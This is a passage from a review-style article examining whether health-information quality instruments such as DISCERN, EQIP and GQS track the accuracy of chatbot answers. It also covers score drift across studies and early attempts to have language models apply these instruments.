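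*Indicators of accuracy of consumer health information on the Internet* (Fallis and Frické, 2002) reported a similar result for 100 web pages about treating fever in children. Pages were no more likely to be accurate if they named an author or if the author had medical credentials, and out-of-date pages were no more likely to be inaccurate. Only three indicators correlated with accuracy: a copyright notice, a web address registered to an organisation, and the HONcode logo (a badge for sites that follow a code of conduct). All three probably indicate an established publisher, and none has an equivalent in a chatbot's reply.

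*Accuracy of information on apparently credible websites* (Kunst, Groot and colleagues, 2002) compared 121 sites with published guidelines on five subjects, such as ankle sprains and emergency contraception. Sites that named their sources, gave dates or graded the strength of the evidence tended to cover more of the guideline statements, but the relationship was slight or at best moderate. Since 113 of the 121 sites named their sources, that criterion could hardly distinguish good sites from bad ones.

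These studies mostly measured how much correct material a site contained. The relationship nearly disappeared when researchers counted false statements instead. For its breast cancer test, *Commonly cited website quality criteria are not effective* reports a correlation of only −0.128 between the number of criteria a page met and whether it contained an error.

That figure looks slightly less bad once the rarity of errors is taken into account, because a correlation with a rare event cannot get close to 1. If quality scores follow a bell curve and every inaccurate page gets one of the lowest scores, the correlation is:

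largest possible correlation = *h* ÷ √(*p*(1 − *p*))

Here *p* is the share of inaccurate pages and *h* is the height of the standard normal curve at the point that cuts off that share. With 5.2% of pages inaccurate, the largest possible correlation is about 0.48. The correlation for the quality criteria was roughly a quarter of that, which is still weak.

### Why generated text might break the link

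Health information on the web varied in quality largely because its publishers differed. A chatbot's answers all come from the same publisher, so they share a tone and a layout and usually recommend seeing a doctor, whether or not the facts are right. Writing a balanced leaflet with sensible caveats usually took some knowledge of the subject, but a language model can write a paragraph like that even when its facts about the treatment are wrong.

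Chatbot scores can also rise without any research behind the improvement. Alshak, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing ChatGPT*, put 45 questions about prostate, bladder and kidney cancer to ChatGPT-4o, then used prompt engineering, which means wording the instructions to get a better answer. The results changed as follows:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| DISCERN (1–5) | 3.42 | 4.47 |
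| PEMAT understandability | 88.4% | 95.5% |
| PEMAT actionability | 25.6% | 84.2% |
| US reading grade | 10.5 | 5.3 |

Ratings of misinformation did not change significantly. The original answers were already highly accurate, so there was little room for improvement. Patients may well find the new versions more helpful, but the gain of a full point on DISCERN does not show that ChatGPT's facts improved.

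A new model version can have a similar effect. In *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods*, Ekenci and Altan (2026) asked ChatGPT the same 61 questions in December 2024 and August 2026. The average GQS rose from 3.75 to 4.82, and the average score on an eight-item modified DISCERN rose from 30.4 to 36.8 out of 40. The share of fully accurate answers rose from 86.9% to 93.4%, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.125).

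Accuracy may have improved between 2024 and 2026, although the change was not statistically significant. Only eight answers were wrong or misleading in 2024. Four of them were fully accurate in 2026, and no answer got worse. The test that Ekenci and Altan used counts only the answers that changed, and with four changes its p-value cannot be below 0.125. At least six of the eight answers would have had to be corrected for a significant result. The two urologists also knew which version had written each answer, which may have raised the later quality scores. The safest reading is that quality scores rose sharply while accuracy improved a little or not at all.

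In the same study, the researchers asked ChatGPT for references after each answer and checked whether they supported the claims. In 2026, 96.9% of the sources were high-quality ones, such as guidelines and peer-reviewed papers, but only 86.4% fully supported the claims attached to them. Six sources (2.6%) did not support them at all. DISCERN raters do not look references up, so they would give a well-chosen source and an irrelevant one the same mark.

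Answers can also be equally accurate with and without sources. In *Evaluation of Arabic-Language AI Chatbot Responses to Migraine-Related Questions* (Aljaafari, Aljumah and colleagues, 2026), four neurologists graded 25 answers from each of four chatbots. Grok and DeepSeek each had 18 answers in the "very accurate" category and seven in the "accurate" one, but on DISCERN's question about sources, Grok averaged 3.8 out of 5 and DeepSeek 1.3.

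### Chatbot answers graded for both quality and accuracy

A direct test requires scoring the same answers for both quality and accuracy. *Comparative quality, readability, and factual reliability of four publicly accessible chatbot systems* (Qin, Shao and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 432 answers about heart failure, 108 from each chatbot, collected in August 2025. Three raters scored them with EQIP and a 12-item modified DISCERN. Two reviewers also checked every answer against an American guideline and other evidence for hallucinations, defined as clinically meaningful statements that were wrong, unsupported, overgeneralised or potentially misleading. The quality scores below are averages over all 108 questions, calculated from the published figures for three groups of questions.

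| Chatbot | Modified DISCERN (1–5) | EQIP (0–100) | Answers with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 4.08 | 61 | 6 (5.6%) |
| ChatGPT | 3.59 | 56 | 8 (7.4%) |
| Copilot | 3.61 | 59 | 10 (9.3%) |
| Perplexity | 3.28 | 50 | 16 (14.8%) |

The chatbot with the highest quality scores made the fewest errors, and the one with the lowest scores made the most. Copilot had a higher EQIP score than ChatGPT but made errors in two more answers, a difference that could easily be chance. This result supports the instruments more than any other in these chatbot studies.

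The study by Qin and colleagues has some weaknesses, though. The two reviewers who looked for hallucinations were also two of the three quality raters, so their opinion of an answer's facts could have affected its quality scores. Qin and colleagues also dropped the DISCERN questions that depend on sources. Perplexity and Copilot, the only two chatbots searching the web, would probably have gained most from those questions. Yet the reviewers found hallucinations in 12% of their answers, compared with 6% of the other two chatbots' answers. The products differ in many other ways, so search may not be the cause, but the result is the opposite of what one would expect if visible sources were a sign of accuracy.

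The match was poorer in a study of rectal prolapse, a condition in which the end of the bowel slips out of place. In *Reliability and readability of five large language models in answering patient-oriented questions*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) had two specialists grade 15 answers from each of five chatbots in July 2026.

| Chatbot | Median DISCERN (16–80) | Median EQIP (0–100) | Fully accurate answers |
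|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 44 | 70 | 15 of 15 |
| Copilot | 44 | 80 | 14 of 15 |
| Perplexity | 43 | 75 | 15 of 15 |
| Gemini | 36 | 55 | 15 of 15 |
| DeepSeek | 35 | 60 | 10 of 15 |

All of Gemini's answers were fully accurate, but its median DISCERN score was "poor" and only one point above DeepSeek's. Gemini also scored lower than DeepSeek on EQIP. GQS scores did not reflect the difference in accuracy, because every chatbot had a median of 4. DeepSeek, the least accurate chatbot, had the lowest DISCERN score. It also left out critical information in five of the ten answers where the specialists looked for it, so its low score may partly reflect real gaps. But a reader who avoided chatbots with low DISCERN scores would have rejected Gemini along with DeepSeek.

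Both tables compare averages for whole chatbots, which is a crude test when there are only four or five of them. It would be more informative to know whether the 40 heart failure answers with hallucinations scored lower than the 392 without. Correlations across individual answers are available from the migraine study, where Aljaafari and colleagues calculated them for all 100 answers:

| Pair of measures | Rank correlation |
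|---|---|
| Modified DISCERN and accuracy | 0.41 |
| GQS and accuracy | 0.77 |
| Modified DISCERN and GQS | 0.50 |

The modified version used only DISCERN's first eight questions, which cover the trustworthiness of a text. The researchers left out the treatment questions because most patients had not asked about treatment. The correlation of 0.41 means that higher-scoring answers tended to be more accurate, with many exceptions.

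The single overall rating, the GQS, probably tracked accuracy better than DISCERN's eight specific questions did because the same four neurologists gave all three scores. A specialist who notices a mistake about migraine drugs will mark the answer down for accuracy and probably for overall quality too, but DISCERN's questions about aims and dates give them little chance to penalize the mistake. The correlation of 0.77 may therefore reflect what neurologists know about migraine, and it could be much lower if medical students gave the GQS ratings.

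The correlations could also be too low because the answers hardly differed in accuracy. The neurologists' average marks for accuracy were about 4.7 out of 5, and a restricted range weakens a correlation just as it lowers an ICC. The same problem will affect most new studies. In the rectal prolapse study, 8% of answers were not fully accurate. By the formula above, the correlation between a quality score and accuracy could not exceed about 0.55, even if those answers got the lowest scores.

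Walker, Ghani and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability of Medical Information Provided by ChatGPT*, also reported both quality and accuracy, for five diseases of the liver, pancreas and gallbladder. ChatGPT's median score on the 36-item EQIP was 16, and it agreed with guidelines on 15 of 25 recommendations. These results cannot show whether quality and accuracy are related, because they came from separate sets of questions and no answer received both scores.

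They also used EQIP in an unusual way. They turned each item into a question for ChatGPT, such as one about the benefits of treating gallstones, rather than rating a finished text. They marked the reply "yes" only if it was correct and complete, which made accuracy part of the EQIP score. This method also led to some generous marks. For every disease, they gave ChatGPT a mark for providing space for the reader's notes, and justified this by the nature of a chatbot.

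### Evidence from readers

In the heart failure, migraine, rectal prolapse and testicular cancer studies, health professionals did all the grading and no patients read the answers. Qin and colleagues point out that neither expert ratings nor readability formulas directly measure what patients understand, decide or do, and they call for tests with real patients. In their results, DeepSeek's answers scored 4.08 on modified DISCERN and Perplexity's scored 3.28, but we cannot tell from these scores whether a patient would learn more from DeepSeek's answers.

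The closest precedent is PEMAT's consumer test, in which actionability scores predicted comprehension but understandability scores did not. If the same holds for chatbots, the most valuable change in the urologic cancer study was the rise in actionability from 26% to 84%. The seven-point rise in understandability may have made little difference to what patients understand.

In the older study of depression websites, the three consumers recorded whether they trusted each site. For two of them, the trusted sites had clearly higher guideline scores than the others, averaging 5.4 against 0.6 for one person and 6.7 against 2.3 for the other. The third person's trusted sites also scored higher, but the difference could have been due to chance. All three had used DISCERN on the same sites, which may have improved their judgement.

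Those websites ranged from personal pages to the sites of large organisations, so readers had many differences to judge by. Someone comparing two chatbot answers has far fewer, since both are likely to be fluent, polite and neatly laid out. It would be risky to assume that people can tell good chatbot answers from bad ones because they could do so with websites in 2003.

Researchers could test whether higher scores mean more accurate answers with a method from *Effects of Objective and Subjective Health Literacy on Patients' Accurate Judgment*. That study used two versions of a mock website about treating depression. One focused on effective treatments and corrected common misconceptions, while the other promoted popular misbeliefs, such as an exaggerated faith in natural remedies. Both versions had the same layout and a similar length and number of facts, so that only the content differed.

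A version for chatbots would need an accurate and an inaccurate answer to each question, each written in two versions, one that scores high on DISCERN and one that scores low. If people understood more from the high-scoring version of the accurate answer, that would be evidence for DISCERN's validity. If they were also more likely to believe the high-scoring version of the inaccurate answer, writing that scores well could make a chatbot's mistakes more dangerous.

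### The case for using the instruments anyway

The instruments still have some use, because an answer can be correct in every sentence yet serve a patient badly. Walker and colleagues describe how ChatGPT listed radiotherapy for pancreatic cancer alongside surgery and chemotherapy, as though the three were equivalent. Doctors use radiotherapy only in particular circumstances, and they disagree about its value. A fact-checker might pass that list, but a DISCERN rater would have reason to mark it down for omitting the uncertainty about radiotherapy.

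Balance can go wrong in the same way. In 2024, ChatGPT presented rare complications of a testicular implant as routine risks. Each complication was real, but the answer could have put someone off a reasonable operation. Ekenci and Altan counted this as a clinical inaccuracy, so a careful accuracy check can catch some balance problems. A check limited to false statements would probably miss this one.

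The instruments also reveal gaps shared by several chatbots. Al-Khanaty and colleagues graded five chatbots on prostate cancer and gave high marks for clear aims, relevance and mentioning more than one treatment. They gave lower marks for naming sources, pointing to further support, discussing uncertainty and describing what happens without treatment. The last two matter a good deal in prostate cancer because many men with low-risk disease can choose monitoring over surgery. An answer can be accurate yet omit monitoring, which the patient might have preferred.

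This argument gets stronger as chatbots become more accurate. The neurologists in the migraine study found no significant difference in accuracy between the four chatbots, but clear differences in how well they gave sources and admitted uncertainty. If most answers are accurate, those differences may be a sensible way to choose between products.

The argument assumes, however, that patients benefit from fuller and more balanced answers, which is plausible but needs testing with readers. It also supports reporting the marks for individual questions more than reporting a total, because a patient can't tell from a total of 45 whether the answer lacks a publication date or the risks of surgery.

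## Are scores comparable across studies and over time?

Suppose that one team gives a chatbot an average DISCERN total of 50 in 2023, and another team gives its successor 56 in 2026. The newer model may simply write better answers. But scoring drift could make it look better even if it had not improved, and drift has four main sources:

- The raters may be more lenient, either because they are different people or because the same people have changed their standards.
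- The instrument may be a shortened or reworded version.
- The cut-offs may differ, so that the same marks count as "good" in one paper and "excellent" in another.
- The researchers may question the chatbot differently, for example with longer prompts or with all the questions in one conversation. The answers then really do differ, but not because of the model.

### Forty-two studies side by side

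In *Quality and readability of chatbot responses to patient questions*, Whittaker and Sun (2025) compared DISCERN scores from 42 studies of chatbot answers to patients' questions. They searched PubMed in July 2025 for studies that used the full instrument and also measured readability. The studies contained 86 tests, each usually covering one chatbot's answers in one study. Versions of ChatGPT-3 and ChatGPT-4 accounted for 62% of the tests, so the results mostly describe models that are now old.

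In 49 tests (57%), the average score was 51 or more, which Whittaker and Sun class as at least "good". They also divided the chatbots into more capable and less capable groups, based largely on how well each answered medical exam questions. The table shows the mean DISCERN score for each group, with 95% confidence intervals. The 2024 column includes one study from 2025.

| Chatbots | 2023 | 2024 |
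|---|---|---|
| Less capable | 48.9 (44.8–53.0), 18 tests | 51.6 (48.3–54.9), 30 tests |
| More capable | 54.8 (48.7–60.9), 6 tests | 56.3 (51.6–61.0), 22 tests |

Most of the rise from 48.9 for less capable chatbots in 2023 to 56.3 for more capable ones in 2024 comes from the difference between the groups. The more capable chatbots scored 5.9 points higher in 2023 and 4.7 points higher in 2024, while scores rose between the two years by only 2.7 points in the less capable group and 1.5 in the more capable group. All four confidence intervals overlap. The average across both groups rose from about 50.4 to 53.6, partly because the more capable group's share of tests grew from 25% to 42%.

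The gap between the groups is some evidence that DISCERN detects real differences between models, since chatbots that did better in exams also scored higher in the same year. The small rise within each group is harder to interpret because companies updated their chatbots between 2023 and 2024, but the raters, medical topics and questions also changed.

Scores differed by similar amounts depending on features of the studies. Tests with three or more evaluators averaged 55.1, against 50.8 for those with one or two (p = 0.04). Adding evaluators makes an average less noisy but should not raise it, so the larger teams may have tested better chatbots or easier topics. The association was not significant when Whittaker and Sun used the exact number of evaluators instead of two groups (p = 0.09).

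Their best statistical model, which used the number of questions, the type of chatbot and year, and the journal's citation ranking, explained 23% of the variation in scores. The rest was due to other factors, including the raters and the subject.

Answers with higher DISCERN scores tended to be harder to read, but the association was weak, explaining only 6% of the variation. It explained 14% among tests of ChatGPT-3 and 3.5 and was absent among tests of ChatGPT-4. Only ten of the 86 tests produced answers below college reading level. Fuller answers may need more technical words, but the urologic cancer study suggests that this trade-off is avoidable, because new prompts improved both DISCERN scores and reading grade.

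Whittaker and Sun rated the certainty of all this evidence as "very low", the bottom level of GRADE, a standard system for judging medical evidence. Observational studies start at "low" in GRADE, and they took these down a level because of poor reporting and imprecise measurements. Researchers in 31 of the 42 studies gave no details of how they had queried the chatbot, and none reported training their evaluators to use DISCERN. Readability scores were also imprecise, because different online calculators can give the same text Flesch Reading Ease scores that differ by as much as 10 points.

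### Raters with different standards

Whittaker and Sun found the most extreme disagreement in a study by Kurt Demirsoy, Buyuk and Bicer, in which patients, dental students and orthodontists rated ChatGPT's answers about orthodontics. Scores for the same answers differed by up to 60 points on a scale from 16 to 80. Whittaker and Sun used only the orthodontists' scores from that study. Using the patients' scores might have given the same chatbot a very different result in their analysis.

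Two reviewers scoring the same pages can also differ by more than the chatbots in the table did. In *Quality and readability of online patient education materials for trigeminal Neuralgia*, two people scored 22 web pages about a facial pain disorder. Their totals for the same page differed by 7 points on average and by as much as 18. Some of those differences cancelled out, but one reviewer's average was still 2.5 points higher than the other's. That is about the size of the one-year rise for less capable chatbots, so replacing one reviewer with the other could produce a similar rise without any real improvement, or hide a real one.

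Differences in rater training could also make scores drift over time. Whittaker and Sun suggest that untrained doctors may reward technical detail over clarity, which would lower the scores of very readable answers. Some 2026 teams, such as the one that studied diabetic kidney disease, trained their raters. If Whittaker and Sun are right, the same plain-language answer could score higher in these studies than in older ones with untrained raters.

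Raters' standards can also change during a study. Someone who has graded 80 thorough answers may be harder on the 81st than on the first. In *A centralized decision-making support consultation response for fertility preservation*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) presented answers from four chatbots in random order, which prevents this change from favouring one product. But random ordering doesn't help when another team grades a different batch a year later.

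### Fifteen items or sixteen?

Researchers usually add up the DISCERN marks and label the total, for example as "fair" or "good". The handbook uses the labels "good", "fair" and "poor" only for the overall rating, Question 16. Charnock bases that rating on the majority of the other marks and the rater's own judgement, and provides no total in the general instructions, the form or the guidance for the rating. The University of Oxford repeats this rule on DISCERN's official website.

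A total can contradict the overall rating under the official guidelines. Suppose a leaflet gets a 4 on ten of the first 15 questions and a 1 on the other five. Most of its marks are high, so the guidelines point to a 5 overall, which means "good". Its total, including the overall mark, is 50, which is "fair" in the usual bands. A second leaflet gets a 5 on seven questions and a 3 on eight. Most of its marks are in the middle, so it gets a 3 overall, or "fair", but its total is 62, which is "good".

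DISCERN's developers did see a use for a more explicit summary. According to *Automatically Assessing Quality of Online Health Articles* (2020), they later devised a scheme for converting DISCERN answers into a rating of up to five stars. Chatbot studies use the sum of the marks instead, and they disagree about which marks to add:

- **The first 15 questions.** *Assessing the Readability and Quality of Online Patient Information*, on a respiratory disease made worse by aspirin, leaves out Question 16 and calls 63 to 75 "excellent". *A content-quality and optimization analysis of YouTube*, on bipolar disorder, also totals 15 questions, although it gives the range as 16 to 80.
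- **All 16 questions.** *Quality Assessment of Hypertension Treatment–Related Information on WeChat* and the fertility study by Wang and colleagues put the top band at 63 to 80.
- **A mixture.** *The information challenge in public health crises*, the thunderstorm asthma study, describes 16 items but ends its top band at 75, so a total of 78 has no label. *Evaluating the Readability, Accessibility, and Quality of Online Health Information*, on opioid addiction, reports scores out of 80 but starts its lowest band at 15, a total that is impossible with 16 items.

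This confusion dates back to at least 2012, when Som and Gunawardana, in *Internet chemotherapy information is of good quality*, described a score out of 80 based on 15 questions that can total at most 75.

The number of items counted matters because researchers use the same cut-offs for the 15-item and 16-item totals. An answer that scores 4 on every item totals 60 over 15 items, which is "good", but 64 over 16 items, which is "excellent". To reach "excellent", an answer needs an average of 4.2 per item with 15 items but only 3.94 with 16.

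### Where the bands came from

A longer set of labels appeared within a few years of the handbook. In *Analyse pädiatrisch neuro-onkologischer Informationen in deutschsprachigen Internetseiten*, Bartels, Hargrave and colleagues (2003) rated German-language websites about childhood brain tumours with DISCERN and another checklist. They classed 49% of the sites as poor to very poor, 30% as fair and 21% as good to very good.

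Later papers reuse the numerical bands without making clear where they came from. The WeChat paper takes them from a previous study, and *The Quality of Internet Websites for People Experiencing Psychosis* attributes them to "DISCERN scoring criteria", but the DISCERN handbook has no such criteria for total scores.

With 15 items, there are 61 possible totals, from 15 to 75, and dividing them into five nearly equal bands gives the familiar cut-offs of 27, 39, 51 and 63. With 16 items, there are 65 possible totals, from 16 to 80, and five equal bands would have cut-offs of 29, 42, 55 and 68. Most likely, someone designed the familiar bands for 15 items and others then applied them to 16, extending the top band to 80.

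| Label | 15 items | 16 items, usual bands | 16 items, equal bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very poor | 15–26 | 16–26 | 16–28 |
| Poor | 27–38 | 27–38 | 29–41 |
| Fair | 39–50 | 39–50 | 42–54 |
| Good | 51–62 | 51–62 | 55–67 |
| Excellent | 63–75 | 63–80 | 68–80 |

The impossible score of 15 in the opioid paper seems to be left over from the 15-item version. The equal bands also explain why "fair" started at 42 in the telesurgery study, a cut-off that had seemed arbitrary. In the opioid study, the average website scored 39.5 out of 80, which the researchers called "fair" but which would have been "poor" with equal bands.

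Whittaker and Sun noticed part of the problem. When a study totalled only 15 items, they added the average mark as a sixteenth, which multiplies the total by 16/15. Where they could check this method against published marks for each question, the result was within a point of the reported score. But they kept the usual cut-offs, so an answer that scored 60 and was "good" in its own study becomes "excellent" with 64 in theirs. That 4-point increase is also larger than the rise in scores between 2023 and 2024 in either group of chatbots.

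Other papers change the cut-offs or the labels. *Evaluation of the scope, quality, and health literacy demand*, about anal cancer websites, extends "fair" up to 56, so "good" covers only 57 to 62. The asthma and fertility papers, published in February and May 2026, share an author but define "average" differently, as 39 to 50 in the asthma paper and 51 to 62 in the fertility paper. Copilot was therefore "average" in both, with a median of 48.5 for asthma and 56.5 for fertility.

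Dividing the total by the number of items gives an average that readers can compare across studies, even when the number of items differs. The labels can still differ, though. *Assessing internet-based information used to aid patient decision-making about surgery*, on a complication of Crohn's disease, reports a mean of 2.93 out of 5 and calls it "poor", but the same average would be "fair" if converted to a total over either 15 or 16 items. The score bands behind these labels are all exploratory, a term that *Assessing the quality of internet resources on pediatric neurosurgery for caregivers* uses for its own.

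### Modified and Brief DISCERN

The name "modified DISCERN" covers several instruments. The best known has five questions, and *Quality and Reliability Analysis of YouTube Videos Related to Neonatal Sepsis* credits it to Singh and colleagues, who adapted DISCERN for YouTube videos. The questions usually cover aims, sources, balance, further information and uncertainty. This version omits all of DISCERN's questions about treatments, its questions on relevance and dates, and its overall rating. The five questions measure whether a text seems trustworthy and barely address treatment choices, the subject DISCERN was written for.

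Even this short version has no settled scoring. The neonatal sepsis paper describes a five-point scale for each question, while two other papers use one point for "yes" and none for "no". A final score of 3 then has a different meaning in each:

- "moderate" reliability in the neonatal sepsis paper
- the boundary between "average" and "high" in *AI-Enhanced evaluation of YouTube content on post-surgical incontinence following pelvic cancer treatment*
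- "lower reliability" in *Educational quality of YouTube content on healthcare waste management relevant to dentistry*, whose researchers found no validated threshold and chose their own for an exploratory analysis. They credit the instrument to Pons-Fuster and colleagues.

Chatbot researchers have changed DISCERN further. The hypertension study used five yes-or-no items, the migraine study the first eight DISCERN questions, and the heart failure study 12 items. All three teams called their version "modified DISCERN". Another version, DISCERN-AI, was rewritten for chatbot answers.

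Removing items changes the score, because a text seldom does equally well on all of them. The lenient rater of the invented kidney stone answer gave it an average of 2.9 on the first eight questions and 4.0 on the seven about treatment. The average over all 16 questions was 3.5, for a total of 56. A team that kept only the first eight and scaled the result up to 16 questions would get 46, which lowers the answer's rating from "good" to "fair" even though the rater's marks are unchanged.

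The shorter, modified version of DISCERN is not necessarily easier to apply consistently. *Domain-Specific vs. General-Purpose Large Language Models in Orthodontics* reported an ICC of 0.435 for modified DISCERN, compared with 0.596 for a modified GQS and 0.729 for a rating of usefulness.

*Brief DISCERN, six questions for the evaluation of evidence-based content* (2009) reanalysed ratings of 388 mental health websites from six earlier studies. The short form keeps six of DISCERN's 16 items, in one group about reliability and one about treatments. Its scores correlated at 0.84 with scores on the full instrument, partly because the six items also count towards the full score.

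The developers also tested whether a Brief DISCERN score of 16 or more could identify websites with good evidence-based content. Specificity was 0.945, so about 95% of the sites without good content fell below the cut-off. But sensitivity was only 0.357, so nearly two-thirds of the sites with good content fell below it too. A score of 16 or more therefore suggests good content, but a lower score is only weak evidence of bad content. The developers also report that 98% of sites above the cut-off had good content and 83% of those below it did not. No proportion of good sites is consistent with all four figures, so at least one must be wrong.

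Some researchers have cut the six-item short form to five items by dropping Question 13, on quality of life. *AutoDiscern* (2019), which describes an automatic rating system, left it out because human raters agreed too little on it. The gum recession study also dropped it. These five items are not the five that most people mean by modified DISCERN.

The official wording has changed as well. For Question 4, raters judge whether the sources are clear. In the 1998 handbook, they look for a reference list or the addresses of the experts quoted. The version on the University of Oxford website adds links to online sources. If a chatbot puts a link beside each claim but gives no list at the end, its answer can earn a 5 under the website's wording, while a rater using the printed handbook could reasonably give it a 4.

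### How researchers question the chatbot

A chatbot's answers normally depend on what came earlier in the conversation. If researchers ask 30 questions in the same chat, later answers can build on earlier ones, whereas every answer stands alone if they start a new chat for each question. A patient might do either, but the two procedures test different things.

Whittaker and Sun's results suggest that the number of questions in a study affects its DISCERN scores. Their statistical model predicts scores about 8 points higher in a study with 20 questions than in one with 5, a larger gap than the one between the weakest and strongest groups of chatbots. The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 14 points.

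To find out why, they separated the tests by what the researchers had reported. In the 44 tests that reported no query protocol, scores rose with the number of questions, while they fell in the 42 tests whose researchers had probably cleared the chat history. This fits the idea that some teams kept the history and the extra context raised the chatbot's scores. But a missing protocol does not prove that a team kept the history, and the two sets of studies may differ in other ways.

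The wording of a prompt can have a much larger effect, at least on readability. Whittaker and Sun put six questions from published studies to ChatGPT-4o, and the answers averaged 28 on the Flesch Reading Ease scale, which is postgraduate level. Adding an instruction to write at a sixth-grade reading level raised the average to 75. In one of the studies they reviewed, adding "in simple terms" raised reading ease from 39 to 55 but lowered the DISCERN score from 36 to 32. A reader who compared the two versions without seeing the prompts might conclude that the model had changed and now gave simpler, less informative answers.

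The same chatbot can also score differently depending on the questions it is asked. The asthma researchers took theirs from popular search terms, which included "Melbourne weather thunderstorm asthma" and "Pollen count". Wang and colleagues used full questions, several of them about treatment decisions, such as how to weigh the timing of fertility preservation against breast cancer treatment. Far more of DISCERN's criteria apply to an answer to that question than to one about pollen. This may explain much of Copilot's 8-point rise between the two papers, though the raters and the version of Copilot may also have differed.

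Chance adds to the uncertainty, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. In almost all the studies in Whittaker and Sun's synthesis, researchers asked each question only once. The asthma researchers ran each chatbot three times and got identical results. They had set the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the wording, to zero. That makes an experiment easier to repeat, but it doesn't show how much the answers vary for patients who use the normal settings.

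Some studies test how chatbot answers vary with time or wording. Martina, Cannatà and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability of Large Language Model-Based Chatbots Versus Clinicians as Sources of Information*, asked five chatbots eight true-or-false questions about orthodontics at four different times. Vassis, Powell and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Language Models in Orthodontics*, had 28 people ask GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about the side effects of braces and similar treatment, using both their own wording and a standard prompt. Comparing the two sets of answers separates the effect of the user's wording from the effect of the model.

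### Separating drift from improvement

To identify one source of change, researchers have to hold the others constant:

| Possible cause of a change in scores | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Raters | New raters grade saved answers without knowing their age |
| Instrument | The same raters grade the same answers with both versions |
| Cut-offs | Recalculate the totals and bands from the individual marks |
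| Questioning | Put the same questions to one model version in both ways |
| Model | Question the old and new models in the same way, then grade the answers together |

Few comparisons over time meet these conditions. Ekenci and Altan came close by asking ChatGPT the same questions about testicular cancer in 2024 and 2026, but their raters were not blinded to the version. Mixing the 122 answers and hiding their dates would have fixed this.

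Separate studies can compare their scores by using **anchor answers**, which are saved answers that every team grades alongside its own material. Suppose raters in 2024 gave a set of anchors an average of 50. In 2026, a new team grades the same anchors, mixed with answers from a new model, and gives the anchors an average of 53 and the new answers 57. The new answers score 7 points higher than the anchors did in 2024, but 3 of those points come from more generous marking, because the anchors have not changed. The improvement is therefore 4 points.

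Measuring drift would take more than a handful of anchors. The differences between the two reviewers' scores for the trigeminal neuralgia pages had a standard deviation of about 8.5 points, calculated from their published totals. If raters in different years disagree as much, 20 anchors would be enough to measure the drift to within about 4 points either way, and 100 would narrow that to a little under 2 points. Averaging the scores of several raters would reduce the number of anchors needed.

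The anchors also need to range from poor to excellent, because raters could become stricter about weak answers but not strong ones. They suit DISCERN better than GQS. DISCERN raters do not check facts against current evidence, so their marks for the same text should stay much the same. But medical advice that was correct in 2024 may be out of date by 2026, so a doctor could have good reason to give an old answer a lower GQS.

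Blinded re-rating tests whether the same raters are consistent over time. After some weeks, they grade a sample of answers again, in a new order and without seeing their first marks. If the second marks are higher on average, the raters have become more lenient. If some marks rise and others fall with no overall shift, the raters are inconsistent, which makes scores noisier. The same check is useful when a language model does the grading, since its scores can vary from run to run.

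Better reporting would make all of these checks easier. The CHART Collaborative (2025), in *Reporting guideline for chatbot health advice studies*, responded to the uneven reporting that makes such studies hard to interpret. CHART stands for Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool, and the EQUATOR Network, which catalogues reporting guidelines for health research, lists six journals that published it simultaneously. The *CHART Checklist* includes these items:

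- the name and version of the model, with its date of release or last update
- the prompts, and how the researchers developed them
- the exact dates and place of the queries, and whether each prompt had its own chat session
- all of the chatbot's answers
- the number and characteristics of the evaluators, and whether they knew which chatbot they were grading
- any test of whether the chatbot's answers were reproducible

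These requirements would fill most of the gaps that Whittaker and Sun found in query protocols. Publishing all the answers may be the most useful requirement in the long run, because once companies withdraw old models, only saved answers can serve as anchors.

CHART covers the instruments less directly. Researchers have to report their measures and describe how they evaluated the answers, but the checklist has no separate item for the version of an instrument, the number of items counted in the total, the source of the cut-offs or the training of raters. A team could complete the checklist and still leave readers unsure whether a score of 60 was out of 75 or 80. Publishing each rater's mark for every item would remove that doubt and let anyone recalculate the scores under a different convention.

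## Can a language model apply the instruments reliably?

Anchor answers and blinded re-rating would help separate drift from improvement, but they would add to reviewers' already heavy workload. In the liver study, each reviewer made about 4,100 judgements. Companies also often release a new model before a journal publishes the old one's scores. A language model could grade the same answers quickly and cheaply, and repeat the grading whenever a new version appeared. So far, models applying DISCERN have mostly agreed only loosely with people. They have done better on some narrower questions, such as whether an answer is accurate.

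### From trained classifiers to ChatGPT

Early attempts relied on programs trained on human ratings. *Automatically Assessing Quality of Online Health Articles* used 1,720 news stories and press releases that experts at HealthNewsReview.org had graded on ten criteria, such as whether a story discusses costs. The programs matched the experts' verdicts 84% to 90% of the time, depending on the criterion.

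*AutoDiscern* applied the same idea to Brief DISCERN. Two master's students spent two months learning to use the instrument, then scored 269 web pages about breast cancer, arthritis and depression. The researchers counted a score of 3 or more as a pass. They left out the question on quality of life and trained a separate program for each of the other five. Their best design learned which sentences mattered for each question. This suits DISCERN because a single line giving the date of the last review can answer the question on dates.

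The programs were right 81% of the time on average, compared with 94% for human raters. A program that gave every page the more common verdict on each of the five questions would average about 71%, so the 81% is less impressive than it looks. That baseline is high because, on several questions, most pages got the same verdict. Only about 14% of pages passed on sources, for example, so a program that failed every page on that question would be right about 86% of the time.

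In *ChatGPT's Ability to Assess Quality and Readability of Online Medical Information*, Golan, Ripps and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT the text of nine web pages about shock wave therapy for erectile dysfunction, along with the 16 DISCERN questions. They ran each page three times and compared ChatGPT's scores with those of three human reviewers. The scores differed significantly on six questions, and ChatGPT's were higher on five of them. The largest gap was on the risks of treatment, where ChatGPT averaged 3.7 and the reviewers 2.3.

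ChatGPT also distinguished less between good and bad pages than the reviewers did. The reviewers scored pages from universities and news outlets 1.17 points higher per question than pages from private clinics, but ChatGPT scored them only 0.45 points higher. It scored the clinics' pages 0.60 points higher than the reviewers did and the other pages 0.12 points lower.

### Forty-two web pages and three models

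Blackman and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test. They looked for studies published since 2019 that gave human DISCERN scores for exact web addresses, and retrieved archived copies of 42 of the pages. Three OpenAI models, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and o3, then scored the pages with four kinds of prompt:

- a "naïve" prompt, which gave no examples
- a "split" prompt, which had the model score DISCERN item by item
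- an "augmented" prompt, which added guidance on using DISCERN
- a "combined" prompt, which was both split and augmented

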